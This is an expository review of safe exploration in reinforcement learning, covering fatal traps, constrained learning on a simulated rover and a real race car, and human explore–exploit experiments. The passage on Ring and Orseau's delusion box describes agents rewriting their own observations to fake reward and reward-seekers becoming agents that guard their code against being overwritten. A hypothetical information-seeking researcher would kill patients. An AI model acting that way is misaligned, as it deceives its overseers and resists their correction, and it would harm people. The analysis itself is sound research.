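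| Chance that the lever is fatal | Information from pulling | Expected information afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.71 | 2.18 |
| 21% | 0.74 | 1.50 | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The agent pulls the 10% lever at once, because pulling it is worth 2.18 bits and continuing with safe experiments is worth 2. It puts off the 1% lever, even though that lever is much safer, because the result is too predictable to be worth a step. The lever it values most has about a 21% chance of killing it. An optimist has no preference between these levers, and a Bayes-optimal agent that valued its future reward would prefer the safest of them if they were otherwise alike. The information-seeking agent is less reckless than the optimist when a lever is probably fatal. It leaves the 90% lever alone until safe experiments yield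 less than about 0.026 bits per step.

The table assumes that the agent learns that a lever is fatal before it dies. If death means that observations stop, as in the models that Martin and colleagues studied, the agent gains information from the lever only by surviving. The 10% lever is then worth 1.85 bits, and the agent does not pull it, or any other lever of this kind, as long as safe experiments yield 0.1 bits. By these calculations, an agent that cannot observe its own death is much safer than one that can.

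Avoiding traps also requires knowing roughly where they are. A lever that the agent considers 21% likely to be fatal may actually be certain to kill it, and the agent will still pull that lever first. The argument applies only to traps that are uninformative. If the skiers' valley without a lift contained a library that yielded 0.2 bits per step, compared with 0.1 on the slopes, an information-seeker would ski down and stay there.

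### Why BayesExp and Inq still die

This seems to conflict with the theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter, which shows that agents that explore thoroughly enough will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Two of those agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by maximizing information gain.

BayesExp comes from *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014), which combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one. The agent normally follows the policy that maximizes expected reward. When the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it switches from this policy to the best information-seeking one for an "effective horizon", the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the total discount weight. The threshold and the share left out both shrink over time, and the smaller share makes these exploration bursts longer. With a discount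 factor of γ = 0.95, a burst lasts 90 steps when the share is 1% and 135 steps when it is 0.1%.

Suppose the probe is rewarded for relaying radio messages and runs BayesExp. Photographs become less informative as its maps improve, but a dive would still yield 1 bit. Once the threshold has fallen low enough, that bit alone triggers a burst of exploration, and the exploring policy dives when the photographs yield less than 0.05 bits. Cohen and colleagues explain that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal because its beliefs about the effects of all action sequences are approximately accurate whenever it is not exploring. If the probe can learn what a dive does only by diving, it can't form those beliefs without diving.

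Inq chooses among plans that *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* calls expeditions. For each number of steps m, it finds the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain and follows it with probability proportional to that gain. It can also continue an expedition that began up to m − 1 steps earlier, which lets it finish long plans.

For the probe, the best one-step expedition is the dive, which yields 1 bit, compared with 0.1 for a photograph. The best two-step expedition is a photograph followed by a dive. The best expedition of any length ends with a dive, because an expedition's value doesn't include the photographs that the probe would have taken afterwards. If the one-step expedition has a 1% chance of starting at each step, the probe has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. Inq is therefore more dangerous here than a pure information-seeker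 with a long horizon, which would still be taking photographs.

Both results can hold at once, because a pure information-seeker avoids a fatal experiment only while safe ones are more valuable. Its prior contains a finite amount of information, so the safe experiments eventually become less valuable than the fatal one. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure an action is fatal would gain about 0.01 bits by trying it, and the value of everything else eventually falls below that.

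The agent can escape this only if it learns what the fatal action does in some other way. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. That is possible for the lever if there is a gauge to read, or for the dive if another probe has gone first and sent back the answer. The dive is then worth nothing and the agent has no reason to attempt it. (Mentee, which uses information gain only to decide when its mentor should act, relies on this kind of outside knowledge.)

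### Agents that can deceive themselves

A reward-seeker can also go wrong by manipulating its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They compared four agents that differ mainly in what they maximize.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it does this once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing, which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5. An agent with a goal programs the box to show the goal achieved, if faking the goal takes fewer steps than achieving it. An agent that tries to predict its observations programs the box to show a sequence that is easy to predict.

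The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing about the outside world from the output, and it can't learn anything else while looking at it. Ring and Orseau argue that this is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designer intended.

They then made the agents mortal by storing their code in the environment, which could read and overwrite it. For comparison, they added a fifth agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. If an action once caused the environment to delete this survival agent's code for a step, the agent would eventually stop trying that action permanently, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

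The reward-seeker turns into such a survival agent. Because the box provides maximum reward, only a change to the agent's code can reduce its reward. The predictor faces a worse choice, because it has to blind itself to predict perfectly, and then it can't see threats coming. The knowledge-seeker protects its code too, since an overwritten agent can't choose good experiments, but it must also keep interacting with the world. Ring and Orseau describe it as only "somewhat more timorous" than before.

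They argue for all this but don't prove it as theorems, and they use the 2011 agent in deterministic worlds. In a noisy world, static from a detuned radio would be enough to lead that agent astray, even without a delusion box. The 2013 agent removes this weakness, and the reasoning about the box still applies to it, since a program whose output the agent already knows provides no information gain.

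Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, partly because it takes an interest in every part of its environment. That interest could endanger the people who live there. Suppose a medical researcher with this objective can learn 0.1 bits per step from cell cultures, or 1 bit by giving a patient a drug that kills him. Over 20 steps, the cultures yield 2 bits and the patients yield 20, if each case answers a new question. The probe's best plan included only one fatal experiment, at the last step, because that experiment would destroy the probe itself. The researcher survives each experiment, so the best plan is to kill a patient at every step.

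A patient's death affects information gain only by ending a source of data. A designer could include such harm in the reward of BayesExp or Inq, but both agents ignore their reward while they explore.

### Experiments in mazes

Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments and reported that their agent behaved as expected. Aslanides and colleagues later compared the information-seeking agent with two entropy-seeking ones in simulated mazes, mostly on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agents could see only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. To keep the computation manageable, the agents planned only six steps ahead and estimated the value of each plan from 600 random samples.

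In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. After finding it, the entropy-seekers stayed there. Their objective gave the reward no value, but its irregular timing was the only thing they still couldn't predict, and it gave them an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per step. The information-seeker had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze than the others did.

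The gap was much larger in a second version, where the agents had separate beliefs about every tile. In one run the information-seeker found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. These results support the claim that the information-seeker doesn't mistake noise for information. In the more extreme case, a tile that shows a random pattern at each step keeps an entropy-seeker "hooked on noise".

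The mazes had no fatal tiles, so they didn't test the claim about traps. Planning only six steps ahead would probably weaken the protection against them, because an agent that dies on the first step misses at most five further experiments, which would yield half a bit of information at 0.1 bits each.

The agent's random wandering would also be dangerous. Once it has learned everything, a step off a cliff and a step along the path both yield zero bits, even if it knows exactly what the cliff does. In these mazes it had five actions, including standing still. If one of them were always fatal and it chose among all five at random, its chance of surviving ten steps would be about 11%. Its designer could prevent this by making it stand still whenever no action would teach it anything.

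## Experiments with simulated and physical agents

Aslanides and colleagues tested their agents in harmless mazes, but other researchers have used environments where a wrong move can trap the agent or cause damage. These experiments were at first only simulated, and more recent work has used a remote-controlled car.

### A rover on simulated Mars

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a real patch of Mars, 2 km long and 1 km wide. They divided the patch into squares 20 m across and based its heights on satellite measurements. They took the rover's slope limits from the design of NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, so it could enter many places that it couldn't leave. A real rover would have to avoid such places by itself, because signals from Earth arrive with a delay of 16.6 minutes.

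The rover received an R-MAX-style exploration bonus for moving to squares from which it could measure uncertain heights more accurately. Moldovan and Abbeel then added their return-path constraint. A policy is safe at level δ if the rover, when recalled at a random moment (after 1,000 steps on average), could get home with a probability of at least δ.

The rover needs a single plan for getting home, and knowing that some way home exists isn't enough. If it knows that one of two exits from a valley is open but not which one, entering the valley may be unsafe.

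Planning with an average of the possible worlds can also go wrong. Suppose the slope out of a crater is either climbable or not, with equal probability. In the average world, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts would get the rover out with a probability of 99.9%. In reality, the rover's chance of getting out is 50%, because if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans in the average world but subtracts a penalty of 2p(1 − p) for each attempt at a move that is possible with probability p. In the crater example, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of getting out from nearly 100% to zero. The true chance is 50%. For a single uncertain climb like this one, the algorithm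 is cautious and estimates the chance of getting stuck at twice its true value.

The experiment ran the simulation for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and used entropy to measure how much the rover's uncertainty about the map fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in map uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
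| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and could learn little more from there. Its planner also used the average world, which treats a climb that may be impossible as one that sometimes fails. The constrained rovers missed some promising views early on but stayed free to move, which mattered far more over 15,000 steps. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied a 98% constraint in the average world without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

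Extra caution helped only up to a point. The rover learned less at 90% than at 70%, and still less at 98%, because a stricter constraint rules out more routes. At 100%, safe exploration was impossible. The results in the table don't account for the harm of losing the rover, so they don't show that 70% is the best choice for a real mission.

These figures come from one patch of terrain, but Moldovan and Abbeel found the same advantage in randomly generated grids of 100 to 1,600 squares, where explorers with a safety constraint uncovered a larger share of the map than explorers without one. The crater is a mild trap, since a stuck rover loses only the chance to see more. If caution helps even when that is the only loss, it should help more when the trap destroys the explorer.

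### A maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested their agent Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor act for it, in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 on 75% of steps, so one step in a trap cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser.

The experiments compared Mentee with BayesExp, Inq and posterior sampling, three agents that explore thoroughly enough for the paper's theorem to apply to them. All the agents initially considered each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A posterior sampler with these beliefs samples a map in which about a quarter of the unknown tiles are dispensers and heads for one of them, even though it considers the real tile just as likely to be a trap as a dispenser.

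The three explorers explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act on 6.7% of steps and earned a higher average reward than any of the explorers. The results are averages over 20 simulations with one random seed, and Cohen and colleagues report that other seeds gave similar results.

The comparison was unequal because only Mentee could ask a mentor who knew where the traps were. Its lead over the other agents therefore mostly measures the value of the mentor's knowledge. Its lead over the mentor is more impressive, because Mentee learned where the dispensers were and went back to them, while the mentor moved at random apart from avoiding traps. Mentee was slow to return to the dispensers after the mentor had led it away, which Cohen and colleagues attribute partly to their approximate planning method.

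None of the three explorers was an optimistic algorithm, so this experiment is evidence about thorough exploration in general. Roderick and colleagues' grid tests are more direct evidence about optimism because they included R-MAX, an optimistic algorithm, which entered unsafe states thousands of times.

### Three current designs

A grid has a limited number of squares, but the position and speed of a real machine vary continuously. Three recent systems learn a model of how such a machine moves. They measure harm separately, as a quantity called cost, and are designed to keep the expected total cost of every episode below a fixed limit, even while learning.

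The first system, ActSafe (Yarden As and colleagues, 2025), begins with a phase in which it ignores reward and seeks only information, subject to a pessimistic limit on cost. It then switches to earning reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the second system, argues that such an agent may earn very little reward during the first phase, and that its guarantee of good performance covers only the final policy.

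Their own system, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. A second policy does the exploring, and before each of its actions SOOPER checks that

c + γᵗQ < d,

where c is the discounted cost so far in the episode, t is the current step and d is the budget. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy from there on. The forecast includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. If the inequality fails, the cautious policy takes over.

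In an example with a budget of 10 and no discounting, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts a further 3. If the penalty for uncertainty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. The penalty might be 4 in less familiar states, which makes the total 11, so the agent has to fall back on the cautious policy.

SOOPER trains the exploring policy inside its learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect. The agent therefore learns to find rewarding routes that don't trigger the takeover. The planner also adds a bonus for uncertainty, which raises the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, but the safety check assigns those actions a higher risk. As with Murali and colleagues' rover, the safety check can override the planner, so a larger bonus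 can't weaken Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem.

The third system, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), draws several possible models of the machine and accepts a plan only if it meets a slightly reduced budget in every model. It requires each plan to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty instead of using a bonus. The agent follows the most rewarding safe plan if that plan is informative enough, and stops exploring when no safe plan is.

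Vignola and colleagues argue that bonuses are hard to tune, and an experiment by Wendl and colleagues supports them. With a small bonus, SOOPER explored too little to expand its safe region, and with a large one it lost reward by exploring too much. The minimum amount of uncertainty also needs tuning. If it is too high, no plan can satisfy it and the agent stops exploring early, and if it is too low, the agent takes longer to reach its best performance. But Vignola and colleagues found that their system wasn't overly sensitive to its exact value.

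Their safety theorem needs enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. The required number is at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ))).

Here D is the number of quantities that describe the machine's state, δ is the tolerated probability of failure, B limits how far the truth can depart from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. The theorem requires about 66,000 models when D = 2, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ when D = 7, as for the race car described below.

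Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their simpler simulations and 5 on the car. They explain that the formula covers the worst case and that far fewer models are enough in practice. That may well be true, but the evidence for safety then comes from the experiments rather than the theorem. They also say that the theorem doesn't cover the neural-network version they ran on the car.

### Results in simulation

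Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and steering a robot between fragile vases. They trained the cautious policies in simulators with altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, to imitate the gap between a simulator and reality.

The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same cautious policies. SAILR, like SOOPER, switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. CRPO and a primal-dual method are standard ways of learning under a cost limit, but they don't guarantee that the agent will stay within it during learning. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the limit on all five tasks. On each task, SOOPER earned about as much reward as any other method that kept to the limit, or more.

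SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it controlled the pole from small grayscale images, and when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that ranged from −1 to 1. The training of the cautious policies had not included such disturbances.

Another test showed that SOOPER's starting policy supplies much of the agent's knowledge of the task as well as its safety. The researchers halved the size of the target that a robot had to reach. An exploring policy that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with the cautious policy available to take over. A version that started from the old policy but could only brake as a fallback stayed within the limit, though it learned more slowly than SOOPER.

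Vignola and colleagues compared their system with ActSafe on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Their system came close to the best possible reward and kept within the cost limit in every episode. On the pendulum, it learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes purely on exploration. Wendl and colleagues had predicted this weakness, but one researcher, As, is an author of all three systems, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

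Vignola and colleagues tried three methods of drawing the models, with 30 models each, and all three earned similar rewards. Two of the methods never exceeded the limit. The third, which drew new models after every episode, exceeded it slightly on the cart task. Its worst excess in any single run averaged 0.025 over five repetitions, compared with a budget of 1.5.

### A race car among tyres

Both teams also trained their systems on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tyres. Delays in the controls and in the cameras that tracked the car made the task harder.

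Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER a cautious policy from a simulator and repeated the experiment five times. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, the cautious policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving. SOOPER again improved on the policy without exceeding the limit.

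Vignola and colleagues also started from 25,000 recorded steps, then ran 75 episodes of learning and repeated this three times. Their system earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the budget. A version that checked only its models' average prediction had higher costs during training.

That last comparison is the most informative because the two versions started with the same data and differed only in how they treated uncertainty about cost. It supports the claim that pessimism about cost reduces harm on a physical machine. However, there were too few runs to show that serious failures are rare. Even if all 225 episodes (three runs of 75) had stayed within the budget, a car that fails in 1.3% of episodes would have a 5% chance of matching that result. The same car would have about a 27% chance of getting through 100 more episodes without a failure.

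Neither hardware comparison included ActSafe.

### When the agent is less careful about cost

An agent could apply optimism to cost as well as to reward. Suppose an agent has five models of a shortcut, which predict costs of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30, and its budget is 15. A pessimistic agent assumes a cost of 30 and refuses. An agent that relies on the average, 12, takes the shortcut, and so does an agent that is optimistic about cost and expects 4. If the predictions were 4, 20, 22, 24 and 30, the average would be 20, which is over budget, and only the optimistic agent would take the shortcut.

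A cost-optimist therefore accepts every plan that an averaging agent accepts, and some that the averaging agent refuses. In Vignola and colleagues' experiments, the averaging agents exceeded the limit in the pendulum and cart tasks and had higher costs on the car. MBPO, a model-based learner that takes no extra precautions about cost, also exceeded the limit on some of the other simulated tasks. Full optimism about cost would probably lead to more violations than either.

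Yu and colleagues' algorithm is also optimistic about safety, and its guarantee allows some violations while the agent learns. That can be sensible when a violation only wears down a tyre, but not when a single violation can destroy the car.

### What counts as a violation

In all these experiments, the agent is "safe" if a number stays below a limit that the designers chose. For the race car, that number is a collision cost that depends on the car's kinetic energy. Vignola and colleagues set the limit at 15 to allow minor contact with the tyres, so the car can hit an obstacle and still count as safe. In their pendulum task, the number is how fast the pendulum swings, and exceeding the limit breaks nothing.

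The limit also applies to expected cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Suppose being dead has a cost of 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, immediate death has a total discounted cost of 100. A limit of 5 therefore allows a 5% chance of immediate death in every episode, and an agent that took that risk each time would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 episodes. Murali and colleagues' rover has a stricter rule, since with high probability it must never enter an unsafe cell. Both teams list limits on individual states as future work.

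Evaluations can also miss rare accidents. Wendl and colleagues normally estimated average cost from 128 simulated runs. If a policy had a serious accident in 1% of runs, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none in 128.

Every episode also ends with a reset, which makes every mistake reversible for the agent, as in other episodic problems. Resetting is effortless in a simulator, and in the laboratory someone can carry the car back to the start. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are difficult to arrange in practice, and both teams leave learning without resets to later research.

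The designers also supply the danger signal. Wendl and colleagues' cost function contains the position and size of each of the three obstacles, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. It would not penalize the car for running over anything else, such as an expensive camera left on the floor. The agents learn to predict cost from experience, but somebody has to decide what to measure, and the agents need examples to learn from. For some simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues allowed the starting data to come from a potentially unsafe policy. The count of violations during later training excludes any harm done while collecting that data.

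Like the methods that expand a known-safe set, both theorems assume a safe start, here a policy that is safe in every plausible model. This is reasonable for a race car, whose builders know a good deal about cars, but these tests therefore don't show how an agent could explore safely without such knowledge.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have traced a real accident to optimistic exploration. This is weak evidence that optimism is safe, because few optimistic learners have operated where they could cause one. According to Vignola and colleagues, reinforcement learning is still largely limited to settings that people can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstrations. An agent that explores recklessly in a simulator may crash thousands of times without causing a real accident.

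An investigator might also find it hard to identify optimism as the cause. A machine may drive off a ledge because it gave the ledge an exploration bonus, but a faulty sensor, a poor model or a badly chosen reward could produce the same crash. If the machine had stored its model and beliefs, the investigator could rerun the planner from the same moment with the bonus set to zero. If the new plan avoided the ledge, that would be good evidence that the bonus caused the crash.

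## Experiments on how people explore the unknown

Psychologists have to infer from a person's choices whether the person values an option more because they know less about it. They can't rerun the person with the exploration bonus set to zero and see what changes, as an engineer can with a robot's planner. The inference is difficult because someone who tries an unfamiliar option may be seeking information, choosing carelessly or expecting a good result.

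### Measuring a bonus for uncertainty

In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) tried to separate directed exploration, in which people choose an option because it is uncertain, from random exploration, in which their choices become noisier. In each game of their "horizon task", a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and one machine has a higher average. The experimenters dictate the first four choices. In some games the player has to try each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times, and knows from the start which it will be.

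In many experiments of this kind, people tend to return to machines that pay well, so they usually know least about the machines they think are worst. If they avoid those machines, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the low payout or the uncertainty. The horizon task avoids this problem by dictating the player's first choices, so the experimenters control which machine the player knows less about. After the first free choice, what the player knows also depends on their own preferences, so Wilson and colleagues analysed only that choice in each game.

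Varying the number of remaining choices tests whether people want information because they can use it. A player with one choice left can't benefit from anything that choice reveals. According to *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, these short games therefore provide a baseline for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguity in general.

Apart from a small correction for preferring the left or right side of the screen, the model gives the probability of choosing the lesser-known machine as

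p = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + α)/σ)).

Here d is how many points better that machine has looked so far, α is the bonus for uncertainty, and σ is the amount of noise. A larger α makes the player more likely to choose the lesser-known machine, and a larger σ makes all choices depend less on the payouts. For example, if the player knows both machines equally well and one looks 8 points worse, the player picks it 12% of the time when σ is 4 and 27% of the time when σ is 8.

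Wilson and colleagues had 31 students play 320 games each and analysed the data from 30 of the students. With six choices left, the students were equally likely to choose either machine when the lesser-known one had averaged 8 points less. The bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30 students, and the noise was larger in long games for 28. The average increase in the bonus was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the increases across students, a large effect by psychologists' standards.

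People add a bonus for uncertainty, but it differs from the one in UCB1. On a 100-point scale, UCB1 would add 167 points to a machine tried once and 96 to a machine tried three times. It would choose the lesser-known machine unless that machine looked at least 70 points worse, even with one choice left. The students' bonus depended on how much use they could make of the information, as a Bayes-optimal player's would. However, it was larger than the best possible strategy required, and that strategy has no random noise in its choices.

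### Why an earlier study found no bonus

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They scanned the brains of 14 people choosing among four slot machines whose average payouts drifted. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 said they had sometimes tried different machines to find out which was currently best.

The researchers fitted three models to the choices. The first usually picks the machine that seems best and occasionally picks one at random. The second, softmax, picks each machine with a probability that rises with its estimated payout. The third adds an uncertainty bonus to softmax. Softmax fitted much better than the first model, and adding the bonus didn't improve the fit because the best-fitting bonus was negligible.

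The result may be partly due to the confound that Wilson and colleagues later removed. Habit could also hide an uncertainty bonus, because people often repeat their last choice, and when payouts drift, the machine they just played is the one they know best. If a model leaves out this habit, people may appear to dislike uncertainty, which would cancel out a real bonus in the estimate. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* used a similar task with 31 men, and its best model included repetition as well as directed and random exploration. I find this more convincing than the earlier null result, which came from only 14 people.

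Samuel Gershman later tested how uncertainty affects each form of exploration. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* reports his finding that people's choices between two machines fit a mixture of upper confidence bounds and posterior sampling. The difference in uncertainty between the machines drove directed exploration, and their total uncertainty drove random exploration.

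Suppose a player estimates that machine A is 4 points better than machine B, and the standard deviations of the player's beliefs are 3 points for A and 4 for B. Under an upper-bound rule that adds one standard deviation to each estimate, A leads by 3 points. If the standard deviations are 20 and 21 instead, A still leads by 3 points, so the player makes the same choice. A player who uses posterior sampling instead draws a value for each machine from their beliefs and chooses the machine with the higher draw. The standard deviation of the difference between the draws rises from √(3² + 4²) = 5 in the first case to √(20² + 21²) = 29 in the second, so this player chooses A 79% of the time in the first case and only 55% in the second.

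Experiments on the brain also suggest that directed and random exploration are separate processes. Magnetic stimulation of part of the right prefrontal cortex affected directed but not random exploration. In a study of 31 men, participants showed less directed exploration after taking L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine. Consistent with this, *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* found more directed exploration in people whose dopamine was low.

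People also seem to start with high expectations of new things. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the best model of people's choices gave novel stimuli a higher initial value than stimuli they had seen before the task. This is a mild form of the optimistic starting values in Strehl and Littman's algorithm. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) found that new options reliably prompted exploration and that people gave weight to both immediate value and future information.

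None of these games contained anything like the fatal lever. A bad choice lost a few points, so the experiments show that people are somewhat optimistic about the unknown when mistakes do little harm.

### Ellsberg's urns

In other experiments, people avoid the unknown even when no danger is involved. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball and wins $100 if the bet is right. A player who wants to avoid the unknown bets on red, the only colour whose number is known.

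Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Offered a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", they usually prefer "black or yellow". Each choice is reasonable on its own, but no single set of probabilities explains both. If P stands for the player's probability of each colour, the first choice implies that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

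Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. A dislike of financial risk can't explain the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Whatever $100 is worth to the player, she should choose the bet she thinks is more likely to win.

The pattern makes sense if people avoid bets with unknown odds.

| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance of winning |
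|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 33% |
| Black | 0% | 67% |
| Red or yellow | 33% | 100% |
| Black or yellow | 67% | 67% |

A pessimist who assumes the worst mixture for each bet chooses red and then "black or yellow", as most people do. An optimist who assumes the best mixture chooses black and then "red or yellow". Both pairs of choices are inconsistent with any single set of probabilities, but in opposite directions. People who have just favored uncertain options at the slot machines would therefore seem to avoid them at the urn.

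In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people neither follow nor wish to follow the standard axioms of rational choice in such situations. He considered their behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it. A Bayesian would reply that the player should settle on some probability for black and stick to it. If she has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones, that probability is one third, and she should be indifferent between red and black.

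### One bet or many

Ellsberg's player bets on the urn only once, so unlike a player at the slot machines, she can't use what she learns in a later bet.

Suppose a player can bet on red or black from either of two urns. One holds 50 balls of each colour, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture, with every mixture equally likely. After each draw, the player sees the ball and puts it back. For a single bet, her chance of winning is 50% with either urn.

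With two bets, the unknown urn is the better choice. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is also red rises to about 67%, so the player should bet on red. The same reasoning applies to black. At $100 per win, two bets on the unknown urn are worth about $117, compared with $100 for two bets on the known one. Over a very long series, she would learn which colour is more common and win about 75% of her bets.

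A player can dislike ambiguity and still choose to explore. If she marks down every uncertain chance by five percentage points, she values a single bet on the unknown urn at $45 and prefers the known one. But she values two bets on the unknown urn at $107 and chooses it, even though she dislikes ambiguity as much as before, because she can use what she learns from the first bet when she makes the second.

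A follow-up to the horizon task found this reversal in practice. Thirty students chose between two wheels of fortune, one with four of its numbers hidden. They chose that wheel 38% of the time when they had only one spin, and 56% of the time on the first of five spins with the same pair of wheels. In the longer games, the bonus for ambiguity shrank as the numbers on the wheels became more spread out, and the students' choices became noisier.

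Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, proposed that people want both to learn about the unknown, because it may offer new rewards, and to avoid it, because it may be dangerous. This conflict would help explain why only some experiments find a bonus for uncertainty. The calculation for the urns doesn't apply to a fatal lever, because a player who dies on the first try has no later choices.

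### Searching near a threshold

Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, studied how people explore when a bad choice can end the round. In their first experiment, 61 people recruited online chose from 21 points along a line. Each point had a hidden reward, and neighbouring points had similar rewards. A round lasted up to ten choices, but a reward below a red line ended the round early, and the player lost that reward. Depending on the group, 55% to 80% of the points were below the line. Each round started with one safe point revealed.

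In the second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 121 squares. In five of the ten rounds, a result below 50 ended the round. The other five had no such threshold.

Schulz and colleagues compared two models of how people learn. In one, people learn about each point separately. In the other, Gaussian process regression, they assume that nearby points have similar rewards and predict the reward of untried points, with a margin of error. The researchers combined each model with four decision rules. Suppose the threshold is 50, the best result so far is 62, and a player is choosing between a familiar point with an expected reward of 60 and a standard error of 3, and an uncertain one with an expected reward of 70 and a standard error of 15.

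| Decision rule | Familiar point | Uncertain point | Preferred point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus one standard error | 63 | 85 | Uncertain |
| Estimate minus one standard error | 57 | 55 | Familiar |
| Chance of beating the best result so far | 25% | 70% | Uncertain |
| Chance of staying above the threshold | 99.96% | 91% | Familiar |

The last rule, which ignores how far above the threshold a reward is likely to be, best predicted people's choices whenever there was a threshold. In the rounds without one, all four rules predicted choices equally well when combined with Gaussian process regression. The experiment shows that people are cautious near a threshold, but not that they switch to optimism when there isn't one. In earlier studies without thresholds, Schulz and colleagues had found that upper confidence bounds describe human search well.

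They also checked whether people search like an algorithm that gradually expands a known-safe set, as Murali and colleagues' rover does. The algorithm classifies points as safe, possibly the best, or likely to expand the safe set. The figures below show how much each property multiplied the odds of people choosing a point, with the other two held constant.

| Property of the point | First experiment | Second experiment |
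|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Possibly the best | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Likely to expand the safe set | 0.6 | 1.1 |

People stayed in the safe set and looked for good rewards there, but made little effort to enlarge it. In the first experiment they even tended to avoid the points that would have enlarged it. The rover's designers would consider this a poor strategy, because a player who never tests the edge of the safe set can't find out what lies beyond it.

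People's caution doesn't seem to have hurt them much. In the second experiment, they scored higher in rounds with a threshold than in rounds without one, apparently because they explored more when it was safe to. Schulz and colleagues also simulated players using the best-fitting rule. The simulated players explored more than real people and ended more rounds early. They scored slightly better than people only from about the ninth choice, when the round was almost over.

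It is less clear whether people adjust their caution to the amount of danger. Groups with 80% of the points below the line searched no more locally than groups with 55%, and their scores were similar. Schulz and colleagues suggest that any threshold may make people equally cautious. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

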